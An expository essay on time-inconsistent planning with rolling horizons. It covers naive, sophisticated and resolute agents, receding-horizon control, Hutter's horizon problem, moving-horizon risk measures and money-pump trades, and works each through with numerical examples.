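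An agent without this resolve could instead commit itself in advance. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours away the drink in the morning because temptation will be stronger in the evening. In the growing-reward example, the agent might set a device at step 1 that collects automatically at step 2. A sophisticated agent that would otherwise collect 1/2 should be willing to sacrifice as much as 1/6 of a unit at step 1 for this device. A naive agent wouldn't give up anything for it, because it already expects to collect at step 2.

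| Agent | Collects at | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling horizon, N = 2, naive | never | 0 |
| Rolling horizon, N = 2, sophisticated (odd steps) | step 1 | 1/2 |
| Rolling horizon, N = 2, sophisticated (even steps) | step 2 | 2/3 |
| Rolling horizon, N = 2, resolute | step 2 | 2/3 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | step 3 | 3/4 |
| Fixed deadline, D = 5 | step 5 | 5/6 |

Until its first plan runs out, a resolute agent with a rolling horizon acts like an agent with a fixed deadline of D = N. If it then makes a new plan for the next N steps and keeps to that one too, it acts as if it had a reset deadline.

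### Dividing 100 units

The growing reward is an extreme case, because an agent that keeps postponing gets nothing. In many situations, the agent gets something at every step, and the window affects only how much. Suppose the agent has 100 units to use up, and using c units at a step is worth log c. Each extra unit used at a step adds less than the one before, so an agent that counts several steps equally does best by dividing the units equally among them.

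With a deadline of step 10, the agent plans to use 10 units at each step. At step 2 it has 90 units and nine steps left, so it still plans to use 10 at each. It finishes the stock at step 10.

A naive agent with a rolling horizon of N = 10 makes the same plan at step 1 and uses 10 units. At step 2, it has 90 units left, but its window again covers ten steps, so it uses 9. At step 3, it uses 8.1 of the remaining 81. In general, it uses 10 × 0.9^(t−1) units at step t.

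| Step | Deadline of 10 | Rolling horizon of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Left after step 10 | 0 | 34.9 |

The rolling-horizon agent leaves about 35 units for steps that it gave no weight to when it started. It never gives weight to anything more than nine steps ahead, though an observer might think it had been saving for the distant future.

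This is a poor result by the agent's weights at step 1. Its consumption over the first ten steps gives the same utility as a steady 6.2 units a step (under log utility, the geometric mean of the ten amounts), although it could have used 10. A resolute agent would use 10 units at each of the first ten steps, like the agent with the deadline.

### When naive and sophisticated agents act alike

With logarithmic utility, a sophisticated agent still uses 10 units at step 1, even though it knows that it won't keep to 10 units at later steps.

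Let m be the fraction of its stock that the agent uses now. It expects to use some fraction of whatever is left at each later step, and these fractions may be anything between 0 and 1. The amount it uses at any later step is then (1 − m) times a number that its current choice doesn't affect. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the total over the N steps in the window is

log m + (N − 1) · log(1 − m) + terms that don't depend on m

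This is largest when m = 1/N. The later fractions appear only in terms that don't depend on m, so mistakes about them don't change the choice. Both agents therefore use a tenth of the stock now, although the naive agent expects to divide the rest equally over the window and the sophisticated agent expects to use a tenth of what remains at each step.

Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents with logarithmic utility save the same amount, whatever their weights. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, extend his result to a family of utilities in which c units are worth c^(1−θ)/(1−θ). An agent with a higher θ cares more about using similar amounts at every step, and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. They prove that if the weights are inconsistent, the sophisticated agent saves more than the naive one when θ is above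 1 and less when it is below 1, with the weights affecting only the size of the difference.

Their proof assumes that every remaining step has a positive weight, which rules out a rolling horizon. But the same pattern appears with a window of two steps. A naive agent uses half its stock at every step, whatever θ is. If a sophisticated agent uses the same fraction m at every step, their formula for its best choice becomes

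m = 1/(1 + m^((1−θ)/θ))

When θ = 2, m ≈ 0.38, so the sophisticated agent saves about 62 per cent of its stock at each step. When θ = 1/2, m ≈ 0.62, so it saves about 38 per cent. The naive agent saves 50 per cent in both cases.

Pollak's result also depends on how the stock behaves. Groneck and colleagues show that the result can fail if the agent has a risky income or can't borrow. The fraction of the stock the agent will use later then depends on how much it saves now, so a sophisticated agent can influence its later choices in a way that a naive agent overlooks.

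### What an agent's consumption reveals about its goal

An unbounded geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 and logarithmic utility uses 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, the same amounts as the naive and sophisticated agents with a ten-step window. Its best plan makes each amount 0.9 times the previous one, and the amounts must add up to 100, so it starts with 10. For any N of at least 2, an agent with a rolling horizon of N steps matches a geometric discounter with γ = 1 − 1/N.

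An agent with an unknown deadline uses the same amounts too if the hazard is a constant 10 per cent, because its weights are then the same. So even a complete record of what an agent used can't show whether it has a moving window, no time limit at all or a deadline it doesn't know. (A known deadline of step 10 would show itself at step 2, when the agent uses 10 units instead of 9.)

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls consumption like this "effectively consistent". The agent keeps changing its plans, but an agent with one unchanging set of preferences would have consumed the same amounts. Donaldson and Selden had shown in 1981 that such a set of preferences exists for logarithmic utility with any weights.

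Other evidence can separate these agents. If someone asks at step 1 how much each agent will use at step 2, the naive rolling-horizon agent answers 10, while the geometric discounter and the sophisticated agent answer 9. But the sophisticated agent would give up almost 38 units to bind itself to dividing the rest equally over the first ten steps. By its weights at step 1, dividing 62.2 units this way is as good as what it expects to do with all 100. The geometric discounter wouldn't accept this division even without giving up any units, because it leaves nothing after step 10.

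An observer could also offer a separate reward at step 12. At step 1, the geometric discounter gives step 12 a weight of about 0.31, so it would give up something now for a large enough reward then, while the rolling-horizon agent would give up nothing.

In other situations, actions alone are enough to identify an inconsistent agent. Ekeland and Lazrak find that when output doesn't rise in proportion to capital, the inconsistent governments in their model save differently from any government with a constant discount rate.

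The growing reward gives a simpler case. If the last chance to collect is at step 2, a sophisticated agent with N = 2 collects at step 2. If it can also collect at step 3, it collects at step 1 instead, even though it never uses the extra option. An agent that ranks all its plans by a single list of weights wouldn't switch like this unless it was indifferent between the two steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove, with a different example, that no single list of weights can reproduce everything some sophisticated agents do.

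### Simulations of inconsistent planning

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several kinds of weights on a simulated version of AIμ, a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Because the agent had nothing to learn about its environment, new information couldn't explain any change of plan. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move one place along a chain. Six moves in a row earned 1,000, but taking the small reward sent the agent back to the start. Over 200 steps, always moving along the chain earned 33,000, while repeatedly taking the small reward earned 792.

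The simulated agent couldn't compare every possible plan, so it estimated their values by sampling possible futures. At each step, Lamont and colleagues recorded the best plan the agent found. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

| Weights | Settings tested | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ^t | γ from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | 0 in every run |
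| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | κ from 1.0 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 | 200 at κ = 1.8, otherwise 0 |
| Power, t^(−1.01) | one setting | 0 |

At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start along the chain, so it never started. At the other settings of κ, it either always took the small reward or always moved along the chain. The full paper says it took the small reward at low values of κ, but the conference abstract by Lamont and colleagues says it did so at high values. The abstract fits the formula, since a higher κ reduces the weight on later rewards.

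With power weights, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one, and eventually collected only the large one. It earned 15,412 in total. Its behaviour changed a great deal, but none of its actions were inconsistent, because the weight on each date stayed the same throughout.

The results agree with the theory about which weights can produce inconsistency, but the weights alone don't seem to explain when it appeared. At κ = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 five steps away is worth 100. Taking the reward of 4 first and then starting along the chain is worth about 89, so an agent that calculated exactly would start along the chain at once. Exact calculation with the power weights also favours the chain from the first step. The sampling method probably made the agent more short-sighted than its weights alone would have.

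Lamont and colleagues didn't test a rolling horizon. In their environment, an agent with a six-step window would start along the chain at once, because any delay would push the reward of 1,000 outside the window. An agent with a seven-step window could take the reward of 4 before or after the 1,000, for a total of 1,004 either way, so it would be indifferent between starting now and starting at the next step. A naive agent that breaks ties in favour of the immediate reward would therefore take the 4 at every step and never reach the 1,000.

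## Limits on how far an agent looks and limits on what it cares about

A chess program that searches eight moves ahead still plays to win a game that may last sixty. Its window limits how far it looks. The server agent with a 30-day goal gives no weight to day 31, however well it can predict that day, so its window limits what it cares about. Both agents plan over the next N steps, act and then plan again. They often do the same things, but their behavior differs when they become better at planning.

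### Plan N steps, take one, plan again

Engineers call this method receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. They want to keep the total cost of running a system low for as long as it runs, but they usually can't compute the best plan for an unlimited future. So the controller computes the best plan for the next N steps, carries out the first step, and plans again from the resulting state.

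Suppose a leak costs 1 unit a day until someone repairs it, and a repair costs 2.5 units and stops the leak the same day. A controller that looks two days ahead compares 2 units for leaving the leak with 2.5 for repairing it, so it waits. It makes the same comparison every day and never repairs the leak. A controller that looks three days ahead compares 3 units with 2.5 and repairs the leak at once, which is the best long-run plan.

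Grüne and Rantzer (2008), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, prove how long a window must be to rule out such failures. Suppose that for every k from 2 to N, the best k-step plan costs at most c times its own first step, and that the best two-step plan costs at most c times the cheapest single step. Then the controller's total cost over an unlimited future is at most

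c^(N−2) / (c^(N−2) − (c−1)^N)

times the lowest possible cost, as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. (They write γ + 1 for c, but their γ isn't a discount factor.)

| c | Shortest window with a guarantee | Limit on cost at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 steps | 1.004 times the lowest |
| 3 | 6 steps | 1.18 times the lowest |
| 6 | 20 steps | no guarantee |

The leak has c = 2, so the formula guarantees nothing for a two-day window. For a three-day window, it guarantees a cost of at most twice the lowest possible cost.

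The proof tracks the cost of the current plan. After each step, the controller has N − 1 planned steps left and must add a new one at the end. Suppose this raises the cost of the remaining plan by at most a fraction 1 − α of the cost just incurred. Then each unit of cost incurred lowers the planned cost by at least α. The planned cost can't fall below zero, so the total cost incurred can never exceed the cost of the first plan divided by α. The first plan covers only N steps, so it costs no more than the best plan for an unlimited future. With the leak and a two-day window, the controller incurs a cost of 1 each day and the new day adds 1 to the plan, so α is 0 and the planned cost never falls.

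These guarantees concern controllers that bring a system to a desired state and keep it there. Grüne (2013), in *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints*, proves near-optimal performance for economic costs as well. The proof assumes, among other conditions, a turnpike property, which means roughly that the best plans for long periods spend most of their time near the same steady state.

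### Weights that stand in for the future

Game-playing programs use a similar method. A fixed-depth search considers the possible sequences of moves up to a certain depth, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the best first move, assuming the opponent will also play well. Lattimore and Hutter count this as a rolling horizon, which accurately describes the calculation. But the score of a position usually estimates who will win, so it also roughly accounts for the moves beyond the search.

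Engineers can do the same by adding a penalty for the state in which the plan ends. If this penalty equals the lowest possible total penalty from that state onward, the controller performs as well as one with an unlimited window. Grüne and Rantzer show that if the added penalty is only approximately right, the loss in performance depends on the size of the error.

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler substitute. Its controller multiplies the costs in the last part of its window by a number λ of at least 1. A larger λ widens the range of starting states from which the controller is guaranteed to reach its target. In the leak example, a controller with a two-day window that counts the second day double would repair the leak at once, because leaving it would total 1 + 2 = 3 units and repairing it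 2.5.

The extra weight on tomorrow stands in for all the days after it, and doesn't mean that the controller values tomorrow twice as much as today. A controller's weights therefore don't show whether its window limits how far it looks or what it cares about, and neither does its behaviour. Control theorists have long known that, under suitable conditions, a receding-horizon controller does exactly what an unlimited planner with different costs would do. For the two-day controller, the change in costs is to subtract 1 unit for each day with the leak, so leaving the leak is free and repairing it costs 1.5. An unlimited planner with those costs would also leave it forever. Grüne and Rantzer point out that we can learn little from this result about how well the controller performs on the original costs.

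### Why a distant cut-off costs little

The loss from a short window also depends on how much weight the agent gives to rewards beyond that window. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 15 bounds the loss from always following the plan that currently looks best, and it covers an agent that discounts geometrically but looks only N steps ahead.

Write the weights by date, so that step t has weight γ^(t−1) if it is inside the window and 0 if it isn't. When the agent moves from step k to step k+1, the only weight that changes is that of step k+N, which rises from 0 to γ^(k+N−1). Over an unlimited future, these changes add up to γ^N/(1 − γ). The weights that the first window leaves out add up to the same amount. Judged by its full geometric weights, the agent therefore loses at most

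2γ^N / (1 − γ)

when each reward is between 0 and 1. The most it could earn in total is 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a fraction 2γ^N of that. With γ = 0.95 and a window of 100 steps, this is about 1.2 per cent. With a window of 14 steps, the effective horizon for this γ, it is 98 per cent, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

Even a very short window can lead an agent to act as it would with an unlimited one. With γ = 0.9, for example, an agent offered the growing reward collects it at step 3 whether N = 2 or the window is unlimited.

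Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent whose loss is almost as large as the theorem allows. The agent gives no weight to the present step and can start a steady stream of rewards at any step. Waiting one more step always makes the stream slightly better, so the agent waits until only one reward is left.

### Hutter's horizon problem

Hutter's model of an ideal agent, AIXI, has unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to a horizon. Hutter regards this horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

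Every way of discounting the future brings in a time scale that someone has to justify. To avoid choosing one in advance, Hutter considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people of age k don't usually plan for much more than the next k years. He suggests either giving step t a weight of t^(−a) or counting only the next β·k steps at age k, where a and β are constants. Only the first is time-consistent, though he says the two lead to similar behaviour.

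He also considers removing the horizon altogether. In one of his examples, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only holidays are rewarding. If the agent has 110 days to live, it does best to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. If it lives forever, it never stops working, for the same reason that it would never collect the growing reward.

In these examples the horizon limits what the agent counts. Hutter's other objection to a long horizon is about prediction. His proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate applies when the agent has lived much longer than the period it is predicting, so a young agent with a distant horizon would rely on forecasts with no guarantee of accuracy. Hutter hopes that errors about the distant future will be more or less random and have little influence on the next action. Experience reduces this problem of foresight,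 but no amount of experience could determine how much a distant reward should count.

Sometimes the horizon makes no difference. If the agent knows the probabilities and only has to predict a sequence it can't influence, it makes the same predictions with any horizon. In a series of separate games, each n rounds long, any horizon of at least n steps gives the same moves. An observer would learn nothing about either kind of limit by watching an agent on tasks like these.

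### One set of choices, two readings

In *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, Cohen and Elliott (2018) study a naive investor who judges a portfolio by what it will be worth m steps from now. Bank regulators use similar windows under the Basel II rules, assessing market risk over ten days and credit risk over a year.

They describe the investor's problem in two ways. In the first, the investor can consider any plan but values only wealth at the moving horizon. The horizon limits what the investor cares about, and these values are inconsistent over time. In the second, the investor always values wealth at a final date T, when all positions close, but considers only plans that stop trading at the horizon. The values are consistent in this case because the horizon limits how far ahead the investor plans, not what the investor cares about.

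Cohen and Elliott set the interest rate to zero, so wealth doesn't change after trading stops. A plan that stops trading at the horizon therefore has the same value whether the horizon limits how far the investor looks or what the investor cares about, and the investor makes the same choices in both cases. This holds only if the investor can always stop trading at the horizon.

Cohen and Elliott call a series of decisions "dependable" if what the investor ends up doing is worth at least as much as today's plan, judged today. They prove that decisions on the second reading are always dependable. Today's plan stops at today's horizon, so it is still available tomorrow, when the investor can also consider plans that run one step longer. Tomorrow's choice is therefore at least as good as today's plan by tomorrow's valuation. Because the investor's valuation of wealth at T is consistent, the same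 is true by today's valuation. Repeating the argument for each later step proves the result.

Their example has one asset and three price moves, each of which goes either way with equal probability:

| Price move | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −0.1 |
| Second | +0.1 | −10 |
| Third | +100 | −0.1 |

The investor can sell the asset at any time but can't buy it back, and looks two moves ahead. A gamble with outcome Q is worth −10·log E[e^(−Q/10)], a cautious measure that gives large losses extra weight. (Their figures use logarithms to base 10. Natural logarithms would multiply them all by about 2.3.)

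At the start, the investor plans to hold the asset for the first move and sell it before the dangerous second one. After the first move, the investor can also see the third. Benefiting from it requires holding the asset through the second, and the chance of gaining 100 makes this worthwhile, so the investor keeps the asset to the end.

| Valued at the start by | Planned: sell after the first move | Actual: hold throughout |
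|---|---|---|
| Wealth after two moves | 0.1889 | −2.4926 |
| Wealth after all three moves | 0.1889 | 0.4741 |

On the first reading, the investor has abandoned a good plan for a bad one, while on the second, the change of plan is an improvement. For a regulator, the theorem means that if a position is acceptable today and the investor can sell at any time, what the investor ends up doing will also be acceptable. But this guarantee holds only when acceptability is measured by the long-run valuation, and here the risk over the first two moves turns out far worse than planned.

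The result fails if the investor can't quit. Suppose an asset gains 1 in each of the first two steps and loses 100 in the third, and anyone who buys it must keep it for all three. An investor who looks two steps ahead buys it expecting a gain of 2 and ends up losing 98. Similarly, a controller that ignores the leak can't stop the losses when its window closes. Cohen and Elliott accept that an agent must look further ahead when its decisions commit it beyond the horizon.

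The outcome also depends on whether there is a final date. If the last chance to collect the growing reward is at step 100, a naive agent with a two-step window waits until then and gets 100/101, more than the 2/3 it planned on. If there is no last chance, it waits forever and gets nothing.

### Considering tomorrow's choices

Cohen and Elliott explain why their investor is naive. To work out what you will do tomorrow, you have to look as far as tomorrow's horizon, which is a day beyond today's. You might as well use that longer horizon today. Repeating the argument pushes the horizon into the distant future, and the moving-horizon problem essentially disappears.

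If the horizon limits only foresight, an investor who values final wealth and has worked out what happens on the extra day has no reason to ignore it. But if the horizon limits concern, the investor can predict tomorrow's choice perfectly and still give no weight to the extra day. Similarly, a chess program works out which replies would best serve its opponent, but uses them to pursue its own win.

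In Cohen and Elliott's example, the two kinds of investor act in opposite ways once they can predict their later choices. An investor who values final wealth plans to hold throughout, which is worth 0.4741. An investor who values only wealth after two moves can see that selling after the first move would be worth 0.1889, but predicts that it won't sell then, because the third move will be inside the window. It can therefore either sell immediately, which is worth 0, or end up holding through the second move, which is worth −2.4926, so it sells immediately.

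| | Horizon limits foresight | Horizon limits concern |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, looking two moves ahead | plans to sell after the first move, holds throughout | plans to sell after the first move, holds throughout |
| Able to predict later choices | plans to hold throughout, and does | sells immediately |

The second investor would also pay up to 0.1889 for a binding order to sell after the first move. Such an order would only harm the first investor.

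Lattimore and Hutter's sophisticated agents show that an agent can look far beyond the rewards it cares about. With the growing reward, an agent with a two-step window has to reason about an endless series of its later decisions, but it still counts only the reward within that window.

### What happens as the agent gets better at planning

When a window limits how far an agent looks, its length depends on what the planner can manage. Window length is the main factor in how much computing a controller needs, according to *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011). Engineers therefore keep the window as short as they safely can. *On receding-horizon approximation in time-varying optimal control* (2023) shows, for one class of systems, how to choose a window that keeps the long-run loss below a given amount.

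The best window length also depends on how accurate the controller's model is. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) covers controllers with errors in both their model of the system and their estimate of the costs beyond the window. Its results suggest that planning a single step ahead or planning without limit may work best, depending on which error is larger. So more computing power doesn't always justify a longer window, although a better model removes one reason for a short one.

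A limit on what an agent cares about remains when the agent gets more computing power. If the two-day controller looked only two days ahead because it lacked computing power, a faster computer would let it look three days ahead and repair the leak. An agent that cares about only two days would use the faster computer to confirm that leaving the leak costs less over those two days. Improvement may still change its behaviour a great deal, as it does for the investor who sells immediately, but the agent would still be choosing what is best over the same two days.

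An agent may be limited both in how far ahead it can plan and in how far ahead it cares. If it cares about the next 100 steps but can plan only 10, better planning will make it look further ahead, but only up to 100 steps. Someone who saw it go from looking 10 steps ahead to looking 50 couldn't tell whether its concern had any limit. Short-sighted behaviour that looks reassuring in an AI model may disappear in more capable models without any change in their goals if it comes from weak planning.

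### Paying to learn what happens later

A direct test is whether the agent will give up something to learn about effects beyond its window. Suppose it must choose between two actions with the same results inside the window. One of them will also cause a loss of 50 units ten steps after the window closes, and each is equally likely to be the harmful one. The agent can give up 1 unit to find out which it is.

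An agent that counts all steps equally but can't see that far ahead should pay up to 25 units for the information, because without it the agent has an even chance of losing 50. An agent that gives no weight to steps beyond its window should not pay even 1 unit, because neither answer would change the value of its options.

The test can mislead in both directions. The two-day controller in the leak example would refuse to pay because its calculation doesn't include a third day. Its engineers, who choose its window and care about the long run, would gladly pay on its behalf. A refusal is informative only if the agent can choose how far ahead to look and understands the offer.

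An agent with limited concern may also have a reason to find out about effects beyond those it cares about, if it can predict its later choices. Suppose an investor cares only about wealth after two moves. If the third move offers a large gain, the investor will hold through the second move, and so should sell now. If the third move offers nothing, the investor will sell after the first move as planned, and can safely keep the asset until then. This motive is ruled out only if the agent's later choices can't influence the distant effect and won't respond to it.

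## Whether a rolling-horizon agent can be exploited

If an agent cares only about what falls within a rolling window, a trader can buy something from the agent while that thing is just outside the window and the agent gives it no value, then sell it back a step later, when the agent values it fully. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable as each is offered but that together leave it with a sure loss.

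### The argument from money pumps

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such trades to argue that certain preferences are irrational. He begins with an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The academic starts with A and pays a dean $20 to replace it with C, $20 to replace C with B, and $20 to get A back, and so ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

The loss proves little if the academic couldn't see it coming, so Gustafsson requires the agent to know every offer in advance. But this knowledge also lets the academic avoid being exploited. An academic who predicts the last swap can see that trading C for B means ending up with A and less money, and so stops at C.

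Gustafsson answers by having the exploiter ask for the payment first. The agent holds A, and the exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, C in exchange for A. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and keeping A for a fee, and the agent prefers to pay. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

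The argument assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about. Edward McClennen stated this assumption in the 1980s, and Peter Hammond worked with a stronger one. The argument also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same, though Gustafsson says in a footnote that revising them doesn't seem irrational. A rolling-horizon agent ranks plans consistently at each step but revises its ranking at the next, so Gustafsson's proofs don't apply to it directly, although similar trades still work against it.

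### Selling a unit and buying it back

The closest precedent is in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, where the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a competitor who repeatedly buys something from a person when they value it less and sells it back when they value it more. The trades below are derived from the weights of a rolling horizon, not taken from published examples.

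Suppose an agent with N = 30 is due 1 unit of benefit at every step. At step 1, a trader offers it 0.01 for the unit due at step 31. That unit is just outside the window, so the agent sells. At step 2, the trader offers the unit back for 0.90. The unit now counts fully, so the agent buys it back. It also sells the unit due at step 32 for another 0.01. From then on, the agent gets 1 + 0.01 − 0.90 = 0.11 at every step. It loses 0.89 in each round and ends the round owning what it owned before. By its weights at step 1, the first 30 steps are worth 4.20. They would have been worth 30 if the agent had refused every offer.

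A naive agent can be exploited this way, but a sophisticated agent avoids it if its window is at least two steps long. At step 1, it predicts that if it sells, it will pay 0.90 to buy back at step 2, which is inside its window. Selling would therefore bring in 0.01 and cost 0.90, so it refuses. With N = 1, the buy-back falls outside the window, so foresight doesn't help.

The trader can still exploit a sophisticated agent by waiting to sell the unit back. Suppose the trader buys the unit at step 1 but offers it back only at step 31, when it is due. At step 1, the agent knows that it will pay 0.90 then, but it gives no weight to that step, so it sells. Every later slice does the same with its own offer, so each round still costs the agent 0.89.

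An agent can sell low and buy high without being inconsistent. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.85 gives a unit 30 steps away a weight of about 0.008, so it would also accept 0.01 now and pay 0.90 at step 31. This is effectively a very expensive loan that the agent considers worthwhile. At step 2, the geometric discounter still wouldn't pay even 0.01 to cancel the arrangement, whereas the rolling-horizon agent would pay up to 0.90.

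### Selling without buying back

Now suppose the trader only buys, offering 0.01 at each step k for the unit due at step k+N. Selling adds 0.01 inside the current window and takes nothing out of it. If there is a last offer, the slice that receives it sells regardless of what happened earlier. The slice before it can't change that sale, so it sells too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier slice, back to step 1. Foresight doesn't prevent the sales, because no slice is mistaken about anything.

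The slice at step k counts k − 1 sold units that would have fallen inside its window, up to a maximum of N. Against this it counts N sales at 0.01 each, as long as the offers continue through its window. With N = 30:

| Deciding at step | Value if no slice sells | Value if every slice sells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 30 | 15.3 |
| 31 and later | 30 | 0.3 |

If the window is shorter than 100 steps, only the slice at step 1 gains. The slice at step 2 has lost one unit and gained 0.01·N, which is less than one unit, and later slices lose more. With a longer window, more of the early slices come out ahead, but every slice after the first window has 0.01·N instead of the N it could have had.

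People who deal with one another repeatedly can often avoid this sort of outcome by reciprocity. Each holds back because the others will stop holding back if anyone takes advantage. The time-slices can't do this, because one slice's restraint benefits only later slices. The slice at step 1 gives no weight to the unit due at step 32, so it gains nothing if the slice at step 2 keeps it. It would prefer that its successor sell, since the 0.01 arrives at step 2, inside its own window, so a threat to sell in retaliation wouldn't deter it.

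This is also why endless offers don't help. If no slice ever sold, any single slice could gain 0.01 by selling. The worst its successors could do to it with these trades is refuse to sell, which they were going to do anyway, so it can't be an equilibrium for every slice to refuse.

People who discount hyperbolically are better placed than a rolling-horizon agent. Ainslie argues that their successive selves can bargain with one another, because hyperbolic weights on distant rewards stay relatively high. Someone who treats today's choice as a precedent for later ones can add up all the later rewards at stake, which together may outweigh the present temptation. This doesn't help a rolling-horizon agent, because its slice at step 1 gives weight 0 to every unit that its successors might save, so the sum is also 0.

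### Paying to keep what it already has

The first slice gains from the sell-off. A version of Gustafsson's advance payment makes every slice worse off, including the first, but it works only if the agent has foresight.

Suppose the trader will offer, at step 2, to swap the unit due at step 30 for 1.1 units at step 31. At step 2 both dates are inside the window, so the agent would accept. At step 1 the window ends at step 30, so the agent values the unit it would give up but not the 1.1 units it would get. The trader therefore asks at step 1 for a fee of 0.50 in return for a promise not to propose the swap. A sophisticated agent pays, because otherwise it expects to lose the whole unit. It has then paid 0.50 to keep a unit that it could have kept for free by turning down the swap.

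The trader can repeat this at every step with the last unit in the current window, taking half the agent's income. Each slice gets 15 over its window instead of 30. A naive agent pays no fee, because it wrongly expects to refuse the swap.

Whether any of this is irrational depends on whether we judge the agent over time or at each moment separately. Gustafsson discusses a defence by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares an agent's time-slices with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. Hedden argues that the bad joint result doesn't make either player irrational, and that the same is true of a series of time-slices. Gustafsson replies that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have different preferences, whereas the slices in his own examples all have the same ones and should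 be able to avoid the loss. This reply doesn't apply to a rolling-horizon agent, because its slices do have different preferences.

Hedden's defence fits a wider view, which *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls Time-Slice Rationality, that every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how an agent is at a single time. If this view is right, the rolling-horizon agent makes no mistake at any step. It still ends up with half its income or less, so an operator who wanted the units would have a reason to change the agent even if its choices were rational.

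### The same offers with a fixed deadline

An agent with a deadline of step 100 responds to these offers differently. Up to step 70, the trader is offering 0.01 for a unit due by step 100, which the agent values at 1, so it refuses. From step 71, the units are due after the deadline and are worth nothing to the agent, so it sells every one. By step 100 it has sold the units due at steps 101 to 130 for a total of 0.30. It never buys any of them back at 0.90, because they are still worth nothing to it.

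The trader can't extract a fee from a fixed-deadline agent either. If both dates in a swap fall before the deadline, the agent accepts 1.1 units in place of 1, and its earlier slices would have accepted too. If the swap would move a unit past the deadline, the agent refuses at every step. It therefore never has to pay to stop a later slice from accepting a swap it now opposes.

The fixed-deadline agent has gained 0.30 and lost nothing, as measured by its own weights. But an owner who wanted the units after step 100 has lost 30 of them in exchange for 0.30. Time consistency protects an agent from losses by its own standards, but doesn't protect anyone who cares about what happens after the deadline.

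A deadline that resets every 30 steps makes the agent exploitable again, even if it foresees the later trades. At step 30 the agent gives no weight to steps 31 to 60, so it sells all 30 units due in those steps for 0.01 each. From step 31 it values them all, and it buys each one back for 0.90 when it is due, losing 26.7 units per period. Predicting the buy-backs gave the agent no reason to refuse the sale, because they fell outside the old period.

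### Keeping to a plan

These trades exploit changes of mind. A resolute agent escapes the fee, because it can plan at step 1 to refuse the swap and then refuse it. In the sell-off, however, its weights at step 1 don't cover step 31 or later, so the best plan by those weights is to sell every unit the trader asks for and buy none back. A resolute agent carries this out and avoids the loss of 0.89 a round, but by step 30 it has sold everything due at steps 31 to 60. After that it gets about 0.01 a step from new sales, while the naive agent that kept buying its units back gets 0.11.

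In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice as a defence, in each of the six forms he finds in the literature. If the agent sticks to its plan by acting against what it now prefers, Gustafsson argues that any good reason it had to adopt the plan has lapsed by the time it would rather do something else. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, it escapes exploitation only by giving up the preferences that the argument was directed against. If adopting the plan removes the agent's ability to deviate, it has used an extra option that the original problem didn't include and that an exploiter could make expensive.

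Some defenders say the agent cares about keeping to its plans for their own sake, either as a second-order preference or as part of the outcomes it ranks. Gustafsson replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything now. Under the mildest form of resoluteness, the agent follows a plan only when it doesn't prefer to deviate, but a rolling-horizon agent does prefer to deviate once the swap is on offer.

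His replies are about what is rational. They don't rule out building an agent that keeps to its plans, and for an artificial agent, whether this can be done may matter more than whether its reasons for doing so are rational.

### Agents that meet no such traders

Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter how likely an agent is to meet an exploiter. If an agent's preferences would force it to act irrationally in some possible situation, he counts them as irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. He says he isn't trying to show that the preferences are likely to have bad effects.

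Whether a rolling-horizon goal would survive depends on the likely effects of exploitation. The trader needs a fairly good idea of where the agent's window ends, and the agent needs something to sell that is due after that. An agent that can only restart processes and replace disks has nothing to sell. If it could also lease out the server's capacity, it might lease out day 31 for almost nothing and rent it back the next morning. After a few rounds, a naive agent might also learn to predict its own buy-backs, which would protect it from the quick version of the trade but not from the delayed one.

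The growing reward shows that an environment can cause similar losses without a trader, but it is weaker evidence against rolling horizons because an unbounded agent never collects the reward either. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses endless series of ever better offers, in which accepting every offer is ruinous. Gustafsson concludes that even agents with faultless preferences must give up some sure benefit in such cases, so giving it up isn't a sign of irrationality. The trades above don't depend on an endless series, since the fee costs the agent 0.50 in a single round.

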